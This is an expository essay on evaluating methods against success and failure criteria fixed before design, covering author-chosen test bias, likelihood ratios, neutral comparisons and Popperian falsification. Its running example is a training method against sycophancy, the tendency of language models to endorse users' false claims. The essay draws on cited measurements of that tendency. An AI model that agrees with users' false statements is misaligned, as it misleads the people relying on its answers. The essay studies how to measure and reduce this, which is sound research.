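# Evaluating a Method Against Criteria Fixed Before It Is Designed

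## What it means to fix criteria before a design

Evaluating a new method against prior criteria means judging it by conditions of success and failure written down before the method is designed. The designer first states what result would show that the method works, what result would show that it does not, and often what kinds of case it will not handle, and only then starts to build. In the opposite order, the designer builds the method first and picks the conditions and test cases afterwards. The choice between the two orders comes up wherever people make things to solve problems, including in information systems, computer security, engineering, and AI safety.

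### A method against false agreement

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, tend to agree with users who are wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) lists some of its forms, such as going along with a false assertion, confirming a botched calculation, or accepting a flawed premise. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured it in 13 openly available versions of models from five families, saved at successive stages of training. Models that had completed only their initial training on raw text seldom dropped an answer because a user objected. Sycophancy appeared in every version that had gone through the later training used to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

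Suppose somebody invents a training method to stop a model from agreeing with users' false claims. The method is imaginary, but the measurements quoted below are real. The author could build the method, write ten conversations in which a user asserts something false, and show that the trained model does not agree in any of them. Or the author could start by writing down the rate of false agreement that will count as success, the loss of accuracy that will count as failure no matter how far false agreement drops, and the conversations in which the method should not work.

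An author can derive that last item, a scope limit, from how the method works. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, train a model to answer a question that comes with the user's opinion attached just as it answers the bare question. The training target is the model's own answer to the bare question, so where that answer is wrong, it should stay wrong. An author who understood this could write down the prediction before training anything. The prediction could also turn out to be false. On two of the models in that study, accuracy on the bare questions rose slightly after training.

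### The vocabulary

An *artefact* is anything that people design to solve a problem, whether a method, a model, a procedure or a working system. Peffers, Tuunanen and colleagues (2007) use the term this broadly in *A Design Science Research Methodology for Information Systems Research*, a standard template for research that proceeds by building things. They include any designed object with a solution to an understood problem built into it. In the running example, the artefact under test is the training method, not the one language model it produces, because a method can do well on one model and badly on another. Irpan and colleagues tried a rival technique that trains on pairs of better and worse replies. It was extremely effective against sycophancy on the smallest model they used, but did worst of all the techniques on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest commercial system in the comparison.

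An *objective* is what a solution should achieve, and it comes from the problem rather than the solution. Peffers and colleagues have researchers infer it from the problem definition and knowledge of what is feasible. It may be a number or a description. "The model should stop endorsing false statements and keep accepting true ones" is an objective. "The model should do well on prompts that open with the user's opinion" is a doubtful one, since it is hard to see why anyone would choose it without already having a method that trains on such prompts.

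A *criterion* is a property by which people judge the artefact, together with a way of measuring it. Irpan and colleagues used two criteria, both measured on MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice questions. For the first, they added a wrong answer that the user favoured to each prompt and counted how often the model picked it. For the second, they measured accuracy on the unmodified questions to check whether the method had harmful side effects.

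The property has to be chosen carefully, because agreement is often right. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), 29% of the non-sycophantic training examples are replies in which the model properly agreed with a user who was correct. A detector that had only learned to spot agreement would get those wrong. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure two rates. The first is the share of correct answers that a model abandons when the user objects without offering evidence. Before any corrective training, this rate averaged 70.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and 17.1% on Qwen3-8B, both small open models. The second is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects when it receives real evidence. On one fact-checking dataset, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure cut the first rate by 32.9 percentage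 points, which would count as success if that were the only criterion. But it also cut the second rate by roughly 50 points, whether the evidence came as a reference note or in the user's own voice.

Judging a method by a measurement requires a *threshold*, the value at which the verdict changes. Ma and colleagues also trained each model on both skills together, and counted this as a success on a dataset if unfounded yielding fell at all and at least one of the two measures of updating rose. The joint training met that standard on all four datasets for Gemma-3-4B, another small open model. If the standard had required a ten-point fall in yielding, the same results would have counted as a success on two of the four datasets.

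A *demonstration* shows that the artefact can handle at least one instance of the problem. Evaluation, in the scheme of Peffers and colleagues, then compares the objectives with the observed results. A paper can openly stop at demonstration. *The Data Hospital* (2026), which proposes a tool to help researchers with data quality, offers a walkthrough as its demonstration and leaves evaluation to later work. The ten conversations in the running example are a demonstration with ten instances instead of one.

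In *FEDS*, a framework for evaluating designed artefacts, Venable, Pries-Heje and Baskerville (2014) call an evaluation *formative* when it serves to improve the artefact and *summative* when it serves to judge how far the outcome meets expectations. Either kind of test can come early or late. A sponsor may want a summative verdict halfway through a project to decide whether to continue funding it, and a team may test a finished product to find out what to fix next.

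The same hundred conversations could be used both to improve the method and to test it, up to a point. According to Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, a round of testing that leads the author to revise the design improves the artefact and cannot also count as a test of it. If the author reads the transcripts, notices that the model still gives way to users who claim to be doctors, and adds doctors to the training data, the hundred conversations have tested only the old version of the method.

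### Before design, before testing, before analysis

A criterion is *pre-specified* if somebody wrote it down and dated it before the stage it will judge. It could precede any of three stages, so saying it was fixed "in advance" is incomplete without naming the stage.

The earliest time to commit to an objective is before designing the method, when nobody knows what it will be good at and so nobody can shape the objective to fit it. An author might finish a method and find that it stops a model from endorsing false arithmetic but does little about false history. If the author never stated an objective beforehand, they can now say it was sound arithmetic, and may even sincerely remember it that way.

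An author who fixes the cases, measures and thresholds after designing a method but before testing it cannot adjust the test to suit the results. After a bad trial run, the author can no longer drop the conversations in which the trained model gave in, make the users less insistent, or switch to a more lenient way of counting. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) fixes its criteria at this stage. It describes a set of gates for deciding whether an AI system may go into use, and reports no experiments. An accompanying protocol fixes the endpoints, sampling, labelling rules and analysis before anyone runs an experiment. Part of its stated purpose is to prevent people from tuning thresholds after seeing the outcomes. But the design and the protocol appear together, so the protocol constrains the later test and not the aims of the design. An author who fixes criteria at this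 stage also already knows the method and can guess which cases will suit it.

When analysis begins, the trained model's conversations have been recorded but not scored, and the author still has to decide how to interpret them. Does "you may well be right, though most sources disagree" count as agreement? Should the author leave out conversations in which the user's statement turned out to be ambiguous? Is the headline figure the average over all topics or the score on the worst topic? Writing down the answers before scoring prevents the author from choosing them to fit the result.

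The Center for Open Science, which runs a public registry of research plans, distinguishes four kinds of plan in its guide *Future-proof your research. Preregister your next study*: those made before the data exist, before anybody has observed the data, before the researcher has access to them, or before the analysis only. A researcher who registers before collecting data need only certify that the data do not exist. One who already has the data must certify that no related analysis has taken place, say what else people have done with the data, and explain why that does not spoil the test.

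A commitment covers only what its author put into it. A single sentence written before design ("the method will reduce false agreement") fixes the goal but not the test or how the results will be interpreted. Parts of a single study can also be fixed at different times. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), a study of models that take in images and text and monitor whether a task has succeeded, reports when different parts were fixed. The forecasts for each judging model were frozen before one round of scoring, and the analysis of a later experiment was fixed before that experiment produced data. The paper also concedes that some of the protocols, though frozen before their own runs, were not originally tests of its final claim.

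### Benchmarks, acceptance tests and pre-registered experiments

Several familiar practices also rest on a standard that exists before the verdict does, and people easily take them for pre-specified evaluation.

A public benchmark is a shared set of test cases with a scoring rule, and it is often older than the method being tested. MMLU dates from 2020, five years before Irpan and colleagues used it. The cases and scoring rule then exist before the design, but the author may not have committed to them by then. An author can run several benchmarks and choose among them after seeing the scores, and nobody can tell whether a method passed until someone has set the score it had to reach. The choice of set-up can greatly affect the results. In research on detecting network intrusions, Le found one comparison that ranked random forest first, with 99.9% accuracy against 98% for two kinds of neural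 network. A second comparison ranked a different kind of neural network first, and a third ranked first one of the kinds that had lost to random forest. Le thinks differences in the design of the evaluations explain the disagreement better than differences between the algorithms. A benchmark can still serve in a pre-specified evaluation if the author names it beforehand, along with the version, the conditions and the required score.

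An acceptance test in a contract is closer in form. Under the UK government's *Model Agreement for Services Schedules*, a supplier submits its test plans for the buyer's approval, usually at least 20 working days before testing starts, and each plan must name specific success criteria. The criteria are therefore agreed with a second party before the test, though not necessarily before the design. But an acceptance test concerns only one delivery and what two parties owe each other. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 46.1* (2026) defines acceptance as the act by which the government takes ownership of goods or approves services as performance of the contract. The government may also conditionally accept goods that fall short, provided that the contractor corrects them by a set date. Similarly, a firm might buy the training method from the running example on condition that false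 agreement in its own customer-service chats stays under an agreed rate. The supplier would be paid if the test went well, but the contract would not cover whether the method stops false agreement in other models or among users outside customer service.

Fixing criteria before a design most closely resembles pre-registering an experiment on a natural phenomenon, in which a researcher specifies the study plan in advance and deposits it in a registry. The two differ in where the object of study comes from. Peffers and colleagues quote an older formulation of this difference, in which the natural and social sciences try to understand reality, while design science "attempts to create things that serve human purposes". A psychologist who registers a study of whether people conform to a group cannot redesign the people if the results don't support the hypothesis, but someone developing a training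 method can redesign the method, and will probably have done so many times before the first formal test. A plan dated before data collection therefore constrains most of what the psychologist could adjust, but for the developer it misses the whole design period, when both the method and the account of its purpose may have changed. Two projects on the same subject can differ in this way. Yao and colleagues studied existing models to find where sycophancy comes from, while Irpan and colleagues set out to remove it, so only the second project had a design stage before which criteria could be fixed.

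## Why a test on scenarios chosen by the method's author shows little

Suppose the researcher who designed the imaginary method against false agreement believes that language models agree with false claims because users state their opinions. Because of this belief, the researcher trains a model on prompts that open with a user's opinion, then writes ten test conversations that each open with a user stating a false opinion. The trained model disagrees with all ten users, but it might still accept a false premise in a question or confirm an incorrect calculation for a user who expressed no opinion.

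Concluding from those ten passes that the method works is circular. Premise by premise, the argument for saying so runs like this:

1. The author has a picture of the problem, meaning a view of what causes it and what it looks like when it happens, and designs the method to fit that picture.
2. The author uses the same picture to decide what to put in the test.
3. A method designed to fit a picture will usually do well on scenarios that come from it, whether or not the picture is accurate.
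4. The method will help people outside the test only if the picture is roughly accurate.

So the method would probably have passed either way, and the pass is weak evidence on the point that matters.

The argument applies even to careful, honest authors. An author can escape it by making the second premise false, for instance by taking the conversations from a log of real users' messages. The third premise is also only usually true, because a bug in the training code, or training too weak to change the model, could make the model fail even on the author's own conversations. A pass rules out such a failure, but few readers of a published paper would have suspected one.

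### Selection, tuning and blind spots

The crudest way to get a favourable test is to pick cases on which the method has already worked, for example by running fifty conversations and printing ten good ones. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, describe researchers who search for a data set on which their new method beats the existing ones. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, note that machine learning researchers can similarly try various ideas on a benchmark and publish only the most promising, or choose a performance measure after seeing the results.

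An author can also leave the cases alone and change the method until it passes them. This is harder to object to, because people develop most methods by trial and error. Boulesteix and colleagues think it is probably the subtlest of the problems they discuss. After enough adjustment, the method suits the data sets its authors developed it on, and its lead on those data sets overstates its lead elsewhere. Much of the adjustment happens before publication, so readers can't see it. Rival methods don't get the same care. When their own method scores badly, researchers look for a programming error, but they tend to accept a rival's bad score even when such an error caused it.

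A test can favour the method even when the method's author writes ten conversations, runs them once, and reports every result. For example, an author who has never noticed that models defer to flawed premises will leave such premises out of both the training data and the test. Fixing the cases before testing doesn't remove this blind spot, because the same author chooses the cases. The author needs cases from another source to expose it.

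### How much a pass should change a reader's mind

Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that a method works and that it is useless. How far a pass should move that reader depends on two probabilities: the chance that a working method would pass, and the chance that a useless one would. Statisticians call the ratio between them the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule multiplies the reader's odds by it:

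odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | method works) / P(pass | method is useless)

Suppose a working method would pass the author's test with probability 0.98, and a method that is useless outside the situations the author imagined would pass with probability 0.95. The ratio is 1.03, so a pass raises a reader's confidence that the method works from 50% to about 51%. Suppose a second test, of the kind philosophers call severe, is one that a working method passes with probability 0.90 and a useless one with probability 0.10. The ratio is then 9, and a pass raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 90%. A working method is more likely to fail the second test than the first, but passing it is much stronger evidence because a useless method would probably have failed.

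Adding more scenarios of the same sort helps only a little. If the figures of 0.98 and 0.95 applied to each of the ten conversations separately, and the ten were independent, passing all of them would raise the reader's confidence in the method from 50% to 58%. But they are not independent, because one person came up with all ten from the same understanding of the problem, and anything that person overlooked is probably missing from all of them.

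Selection is a further problem because a useless method will probably win at least one comparison by luck if there are enough of them. If it has a 5% chance of beating an established method in each independent comparison, its chance of winning at least once in *k* comparisons is 1 − 0.95^*k*. The right-hand column below shows how confident a reader should be that the method works after learning that it won at least once, assuming the reader started at 50% and a working method would win any one comparison with probability 0.80.

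| Comparisons tried | Chance of at least one false win | Confidence warranted by a win |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | 40% | 71% |
| 20 | 64% | 61% |

If the paper reports one winning comparison and omits the other nineteen, readers will think the top row applies when the bottom row does. Real comparisons often use similar data and so are not fully independent. The chance of a false win still grows with the number of comparisons, but more slowly than the formula implies.

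A field can produce this effect even if most of its researchers behave well. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams with the same promising idea, which does not work. Eight teams get disappointing results and publish nothing. The ninth gets good results by luck and the tenth by repeatedly adjusting the method, so readers see only two papers, both favourable.

### What happens when authors grade their own methods

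The blog post *The self-assessment trap* (Simply Statistics, 2011) describes a series of talks at a genomics meeting about programs that align short stretches of DNA sequence. Every speaker showed a results table that ranked their own program first and a program called Bowtie second. The writer, who was sitting next to Bowtie's developer, concluded that Bowtie was the best of them. The second-place rankings support this conclusion because each speaker had a stake only in which program came first.

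The post took its title from *The self-assessment trap* (Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky, 2011), a letter published the same month. Norel and colleagues surveyed 57 papers in which researchers assessed their own methods, and found none that presented a method as good but not the best. Most of the papers that reported the best performance measured it in only one or two ways. When researchers used more than two measures, most of their methods did not come first on all of them. Norel and colleagues put much of the blame on journals and referees, who require authors to compare their methods with others and so force them to be "judge, jury and executioner".

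Boulesteix and colleagues searched seven leading journals in bioinformatics, computational statistics and machine learning from 2010 to 2012 for papers on supervised classification, the task of learning from labelled examples which category a new case belongs to. They found 55 that compared at least two methods on real data. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none reported that it did worse than the existing ones. About a third of the 43 claimed that the new method was generally superior, a third that it was similarly accurate with some other advantage such as speed, and a third only that it performed about as well as the competition. The other 12 papers, which serve as a rough control group, compared only existing methods, and 5 of them named no clear winner. Boulesteix and colleagues acknowledge that the journals were not a random sample and that sorting the conclusions into these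 groups took judgement.

An unbroken run of wins is suspicious, but it may have innocent explanations, such as researchers dropping the methods that lose or new methods really being better than old ones. Peters, Brenner and colleagues (2018) point out in *Putting benchmarks in their rightful place* that when essentially every paper on a new method claims to beat all the others, the claims cannot all be correct. This argument does not establish how many are wrong.

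Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, checked whether new methods do better in their inventors' comparisons than in other people's. They studied methods for cleaning up the raw data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA at about 450,000 sites. Researchers who introduce a method B compare it with an older method A. Later, other researchers compare A and B again, either when they introduce a method C or in a study with no new method. These researchers have no stake in whether A beats B. Buchka and colleagues could therefore compare the result B's inventors got with the result others got for the same two methods. Because the pair is the same both times, a general tendency for newer methods to be better cannot explain a difference.

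They found 19 such pairs. The newer method won 18 of the 19 comparisons (94.7%) that its own authors ran. In 77 later comparisons by people with no stake in either method, it won 64.3%, counting ties as half. A second analysis covered 28 pairs and counted each comparison within a paper separately. In that analysis, the newer method won 83.2% of the time when its own authors ran the comparison and 61.2% when other people did.

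Both later figures are above 50%, so newer methods in general did tend to be better. But, as in the 0.98 against 0.95 problem, nearly every paper that introduced a method reported a win, so a reader could not use that win to tell which methods would hold up.

The study has weaknesses, most of which Buchka and colleagues list. They did not search the literature systematically. The person extracting the results knew which papers came from a method's inventors, and expected those papers to be favourable. They recorded which method won each comparison but not by how much, and the comparisons overlapped too much for them to calculate confidence intervals. Favouritism may also not explain the whole gap. Inventors know how to set up their own method, and later researchers may have set it up badly or used it on kinds of data its inventors did not have in mind.

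### Making a useless method win

In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) invented a method that they expected to be no improvement, to remove doubt about whether it was good. The method, AINET, modifies the elastic net, a standard statistical technique that predicts an outcome from many variables and penalises the model for relying on too many of them. AINET uses a second technique, random forest, to set the penalty for each variable. This sounds plausible, but for the kind of data they planned to simulate, they saw no reason to expect it to outperform the ordinary elastic net.

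They registered a protocol with 128 simulated scenarios meant to resemble medical prediction problems, and ran it. AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net and no better than logistic regression, the simplest method in the comparison. Then they set out to make it win:

1. They changed how they generated the data, so that only a few variables mattered and one of the effects was non-linear. AINET now beat logistic regression in some conditions, namely those with few recorded outcomes for each variable in the model.
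2. AINET still hardly improved on the elastic net, so they dropped the elastic net from the comparison. They could defend this by saying that the three remaining rivals covered a less flexible method, a more flexible one and a comparably flexible one.
3. In some conditions AINET still did no better than the remaining rivals, so they reported only the conditions with few outcomes per variable. They could defend this too, either because journals want short papers or by describing AINET after the fact as a method for data with many variables and few patients.

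A referee might have noticed that the elastic net was missing. But as Pawel and colleagues point out, without a registered protocol a referee can't know about some other changes, such as a switch to a different performance measure.

This experiment is evidence of how far an author can skew a comparison, not of how often authors do it. Pawel and colleagues think deliberate abuse is far from the norm. They worry more about honest researchers who make the same choices one by one, each for a reason that seems good at the time. Some of these choices are very small, such as what to do about missing scores and how to turn scores into a ranking. In a thesis on evaluating methods, Sauer extended an existing benchmark study to see how much its results depended on such decisions, which researchers seldom discuss, and found that they were easy to exploit to get a favourable result.

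### A dispute over who runs the study

Evidence from software engineering supports the same conclusion but is more contested. Researchers there build models to predict which parts of a program contain defects, and their published results conflict. *Researcher bias* (Shepperd, Bowes and Hall, 2014) pooled the relevant high-quality studies to explain the differences in reported performance. The most important factor was which research group had run the experiment, which mattered more than the learning algorithm used.

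A published reply, *Comments on "Researcher bias"*, challenged this, arguing that each research group tends to work with certain data sets and certain families of metrics (the measurements of code that go into the model), so it is hard to separate the effect of the group from the effect of its materials. After reducing that overlap, the critics found that the group mattered less than the family of metrics. Shepperd, Hall and Bowes (2017) answered in *Authors' Reply to "Comments on 'Researcher Bias'"* that the re-analysis had used only 21% of their original data, and they maintained that the problem of researcher bias remained.

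Both sides measured something slightly different from what Buchka and colleagues measured, since a group can get consistently high or low scores without favouring a method of its own, for example because it is more skilled or works with easier data. But the critics' explanation does not help an author who picks the test material. If results depend on which data and metrics a group habitually uses, they depend on the group's choices, and an author who chooses the scenarios is making choices of that kind.

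### Neutral comparisons

Boulesteix and colleagues want researchers who propose a new method to illustrate it and leave comparisons to others. They call a comparison study neutral if its main point is the comparison, its authors are reasonably impartial, and they choose the criteria, methods and data sets in a rational way. Impartiality is a matter of degree. Someone who published a rival method six months ago is less likely to be impartial than a consultant who has used several of the methods on clients' data.

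A reader can look for neutral comparisons of older methods in papers that introduce a new one, by ignoring the results for the new method. The blogger did this with Bowtie, and some of the later comparisons that Buchka and colleagues counted come from such papers. Boulesteix and colleagues warn against relying on them too heavily. Researchers who introduce a method spend most of their effort on it, and may give the older ones too little attention to get the best out of them.

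Dedicated neutral studies also have limits. The 12 that Boulesteix and colleagues found used a median of five data sets, which they think is probably too few given how much performance varies between data sets. The choice of data sets and measures is always somewhat arbitrary, whoever makes it, and no method works well on everything. Boulesteix and colleagues suggest pooling the results of many neutral studies, as medical researchers pool clinical trials.

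### A framework for judging definitions of AGI

Sometimes one person designs the method, picks the cases and does the scoring. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes a framework for assessing definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad human-like ability, which different organisations define in incompatible ways. The framework rates a definition on five criteria and includes an audit of who wrote it, who has an interest in it, who certifies that a system meets it, and who may revise it.

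To demonstrate the framework, Aguilera Briones collected definitions of AGI and sorted them into five families by what counts as an achievement under each, such as performing tasks, replacing human labour or learning new skills efficiently. A sixth position is to refuse to measure AGI at all. The test case was a stylised claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three families did not, and the economic family was inconclusive because evidence about AI replacing workers was lacking.

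The framework's premises make its result likely. Aguilera Briones starts from the view that definitions of AGI disagree because they measure different things, and then groups them by what they measure, so differing verdicts are likely before any scoring begins. The success conditions fit the framework just as closely. One is that a useful instrument must evaluate the authority behind a definition, and the framework contains an audit that does so. The requirements and the framework appear in the same paper, so it is unclear whether the requirements came first. The selection rule also excludes the company safety levels and contract clauses that use AGI-like thresholds to decide real matters, leaving them subject only to the audit.

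Aguilera Briones acknowledges that one person chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, and publishes the selection rule so that others can contest it. The paper does not claim to have validated the framework. It states that validation would still require independent users, checks on whether different raters agree, and cases from outside the author's own collection.

### What authors know, and what their scenarios can establish

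An author could object that they are best placed to choose the test because they have spent months with the problem, whereas an outsider may test the method on inputs that nobody would ever give it. This objection has some merit. Boulesteix and colleagues admit that neutral studies apply every method in the same standard way, and that a method that does badly in them might do better when used by someone who understands the data.

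But this is a reason to ask the author which *kinds* of case matter, not to let the author pick the individual cases after seeing how the method does on them. Someone who knows the problem well should also know where the method is likely to struggle, and Pawel and colleagues want referees to encourage authors to explore those conditions. An author who claims the expertise to choose the right cases but presents only successes has not used that expertise to look for failures. An expert also can't choose cases they haven't thought of.

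Scenarios chosen by the author are still enough to show that a method *can* work, because one real success establishes this, however the author found it. For example, ten conversations in which the trained model politely declines to agree that the Sun orbits the Earth prove that the training can produce a model that does this. Chosen scenarios can also help explain the method. A reader may learn more from one well-chosen conversation, with a note on what the untrained model replied, than from a page of description.

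Scenarios chosen by the method's author cannot show how often the method works, because the author did not draw them from the conversations users actually have. They also cannot establish that the method beats its rivals or that it has no serious failures in other scenarios. *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* makes a similar point about biology in its first rule: applying a new method to data and getting plausible, interesting results is not enough to establish that it has advantages over existing methods.

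A test on scenarios chosen by the method's author is most informative when the method fails. If a working method passes with probability 0.98 and a useless one with probability 0.95, a pass raises a reader's confidence that the method works from 50% to about 51%. A failure has probability 0.02 if the method works and 0.05 if it is useless, so it lowers that confidence from 50% to 29%. If the author had claimed that the method would work in those scenarios, a failure refutes the claim. But an author who can choose the scenarios after seeing the results can leave out the failures, so readers may never see the most informative results.

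## How naming failures in advance makes a claim testable

An author can most easily leave out failures when nobody has said what would count as one. The philosopher Karl Popper thought that a theory with no possible failures was not scientific. In *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper (1957) described puzzling since 1919 over when a theory should count as science. He had come to regard Marx's theory of history and Freud's psychoanalysis as pseudosciences because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) explains, he thought their supporters could always adjust them afterwards to explain whatever had happened. Einstein's theory of relativity, by contrast, led to specific predictions that might have turned out false. Popper concluded that a good theory forbids certain things from happening, and that the more it forbids, the better (reprinted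 in Conversational Leadership's *Science as Falsification*).

By this standard, "the method reduces false agreement" is hardly a claim at all. Suppose that after training, the model from the running example endorses users' false statements as often as before. The author can reply that it now hedges when it agrees, and that only firm endorsements should count. If firm endorsements have not fallen either, the author can say that the users in the test were unusually pushy and the method is for ordinary users. If ordinary users then get one fewer false endorsement per thousand conversations, that is a reduction, since nobody said how large it had to be. To close these escape routes, the author has to attach a measure, a population and a threshold:

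*In conversations drawn at random from an assistant's logs, in which a user states something false, the trained model endorses the falsehood less than 5% of the time, according to two raters who do not know which model wrote the reply.*

A rate of 5% or more in those conversations would refute this claim. Popper wanted investigators to agree on such criteria of refutation "beforehand". But Rubin (2025) points out in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* that Popper treated this agreement as tentative, and thought investigators could revise it later if criticism produced a better interpretation.

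### Rescuing a claim after a bad result

Suppose the raters find that the trained model endorsed 12% of the falsehoods. The author may still believe in the method and look for a way to save it. Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's approach, thought scientists routinely do this by keeping a "hard core" of propositions and surrounding it with a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which they adjust when results contradict their predictions. He accepted this practice, but judged each new version of the theory by whether it predicted something new and unexpected, and whether the prediction came true.

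The author could say that the sampled conversations were not typical, which explains the 12% but predicts nothing else. Or the author could say that the model gives in when users repeat themselves, because each training prompt stated the user's opinion only once. That explanation predicts that failures in a fresh sample will cluster in conversations where the user repeats the claim, which anyone can check. The original claim has failed either way, but the second explanation provides a new claim to test.

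An attempt to rescue a theory can also conflict with what people already know. Chemists once believed that burning substances give off a material called phlogiston. When chemists found that some substances gain weight as they burn, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston has negative weight, so losing it makes a substance heavier. But nothing else was known to have negative weight, and many objects get lighter when they burn.

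But sometimes the excuse is correct. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued that scientists never test a claim by itself, because deriving a prediction from it takes further assumptions. Testing the training method also means assuming that the training code ran properly, the raters understood their instructions, and the logs are what they appear to be. If the model fails, any of these assumptions could be at fault.

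In 1919, astronomers used a solar eclipse to test Einstein's prediction that the Sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds. Two expeditions produced three results. Two supported Einstein, and the third, from Sobral in Brazil, seemed to refute him. The astronomers discarded the third because the Sun's heat had damaged a mirror. The philosopher Deborah Mayo defends them, arguing that the data gave them good evidence about the mirror. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Hudson replied that astronomers at the time had legitimate reason to question whether the third result was unreliable, and Mayo answered that it was still suspect enough to discard.

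Duhem's point means that no single failure logically forces an author to give up a method. But an excuse is also a claim that people can test. If the author blames the raters, two new raters can score the same transcripts to see whether they agree with the old ones. The author can also write down before testing which breakdowns would void the test and how to detect them. For example, the author could specify that the result won't count if the raters disagree on more than one conversation in ten. An excuse not on this list could still be right, but the author should have to produce separate evidence for it.

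### Failure conditions and scope limits

An author who writes "we expect some failures" might mean a failure condition or a scope limit. A failure condition is a result that would refute the claim, such as a failure rate of 5% or more in the conversations the claim covers. A scope limit is a kind of case where the author predicts the method won't work, so failure there doesn't count against the claim. Many papers have a limitations paragraph with a line like "the method may struggle with insistent users". This scope limit is vague, and readers can't tell from it what result would make the author withdraw the claim.

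The method of Irpan and colleagues has a more exact scope limit, since it should not help where the model gets the bare question wrong. Suppose the researcher in the running example uses this method and limits the 5% claim to falsehoods that the untrained model can correct when asked neutrally. If the untrained model endorses 80% of the other falsehoods, the researcher might separately predict that the trained model will still endorse at least 70% of them. The test then has four possible outcomes.

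**The author predicts success and the method succeeds.** The trained model endorses less than 5% of the statements it knows to be false. This result supports the claim that the method works. It also gives some support to the author's explanation of why, though other explanations may predict the same result.

**If the author predicts success and the method fails**, the result meets the failure condition and defeats the claim, unless one of the excuses above passes its own test. The result also counts against the account of how the method works, since the author based the prediction on it.

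**The author predicts failure and the method fails.** The trained model still endorses 75% of the falsehoods it mistakes for facts. This may be good evidence for the author's account, though it doesn't make the method more useful. Popper recommended "crucial" tests, in which the theory and a serious rival predict different results. A rival account here might be that the training simply teaches the model to contradict users. If it did, the model should also endorse fewer of the falsehoods it mistakes for facts, and it does not. If every account would have led people to expect a failure, such as one on a language the model has never seen, that failure doesn't support one account over another.

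**The author predicts failure and the method succeeds.** The trained model endorses only 20% of the falsehoods it had mistaken for facts. The method is more useful in these cases than the author predicted, but the result is evidence against the author's account, which held that the training had no way to correct those answers. The author also relies on that account to predict what the method will do in untested cases. The rival account may be right, and the model may now contradict all users, including those who are correct. Similarly, when Ma and colleagues trained a model to resist pressure, it became much worse at accepting real evidence. The author should therefore test the model with users who make true statements before calling the result a success.

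How surprising a success is depends on its size, so scope limits need thresholds too. Irpan and colleagues saw accuracy on bare questions rise slightly for two models, which might be chance. An author who had predicted "no change" without saying how much change would matter could not tell whether the prediction had failed.

### Harmless failures and too many exceptions

An author can follow all this advice and still risk nothing by naming only failures that will never happen. For instance, the author might promise to withdraw the method if the trained model endorses more than 95% of falsehoods or stops producing grammatical sentences. A useless method would avoid both failures, so avoiding them doesn't show that the method works.

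Adding many scope limits also makes a claim harder to test. The author might exclude insistent users, users who claim expertise, long conversations, medicine and politics, until almost no conversations are left in which the method could fail. *Karl Popper on the Web* explains that Popper measured the boldness of an idea by how many possibilities it rules out, and called a change to a theory an "immunizing stratagem" if it made the theory less testable. Each exception makes the claim somewhat less testable, even when the author states it honestly and in advance.

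Some exceptions are still worth making if they keep the claim true, but readers need to know how much of the intended use remains. Suppose the untrained model endorses 30% of falsehoods in every kind of conversation. Training reduces this to 5% in the 40% of conversations that the claim covers and changes nothing in the other 60%. The trained model then endorses 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20% of falsehoods overall. The claim is true, but a company that heard only the 5% figure would be badly misled. Reporting the share of conversations excluded, and testing the method on them as well, avoids this.

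### How severe a test is

Even a bold claim can pass a weak test. Mayo calls a test severe to the extent that the claim would probably have failed it if it were false. She explains why this matters for pre-registration in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale*, a 2026 post on the blog Error Statistics.

Suppose the claim is that the trained model endorses less than 5% of falsehoods, and it endorses none in 20 independent conversations. If the true rate were exactly 5%, just missing the target, the chance of a perfect score would still be 0.95^20, or 36%. The claim has therefore passed with a severity of 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. If the model endorses none in 100 conversations, that chance falls to 0.95^100, or 0.6%, and the severity rises to 0.994. The calculation uses exactly 5% because any higher rate would make a perfect score less likely and the failure easier to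 detect.

| Conversations without a failure | Chance of this if the true rate is 5% | Severity for "below 5%" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 36% | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.994 |

Severity is measured for a particular claim and result, so the same 20 conversations may test a weaker claim quite severely. If the true failure rate were 14%, the chance of no failures in 20 would be about 5%, so the claim that the rate is below 14% passes with a severity of about 0.95. Unlike the likelihood ratio, this calculation does not depend on how often a working method would pass, but anyone deciding how many conversations to run needs to consider that too.

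The figures are also valid only if the author would have reported any other result. Suppose the author scores 100 conversations, reads the failures, and sets aside up to three of them as "ambiguous" for reasons thought of while reading them. If the true failure rate is 5%, the chance of three failures or fewer is 26%. The paper would still report a perfect score on at least 97 conversations, but the severity would fall from 0.994 to 0.74. Readers could detect this if a rule for ambiguous cases had been written before anyone scored the conversations, but not from the published data alone.

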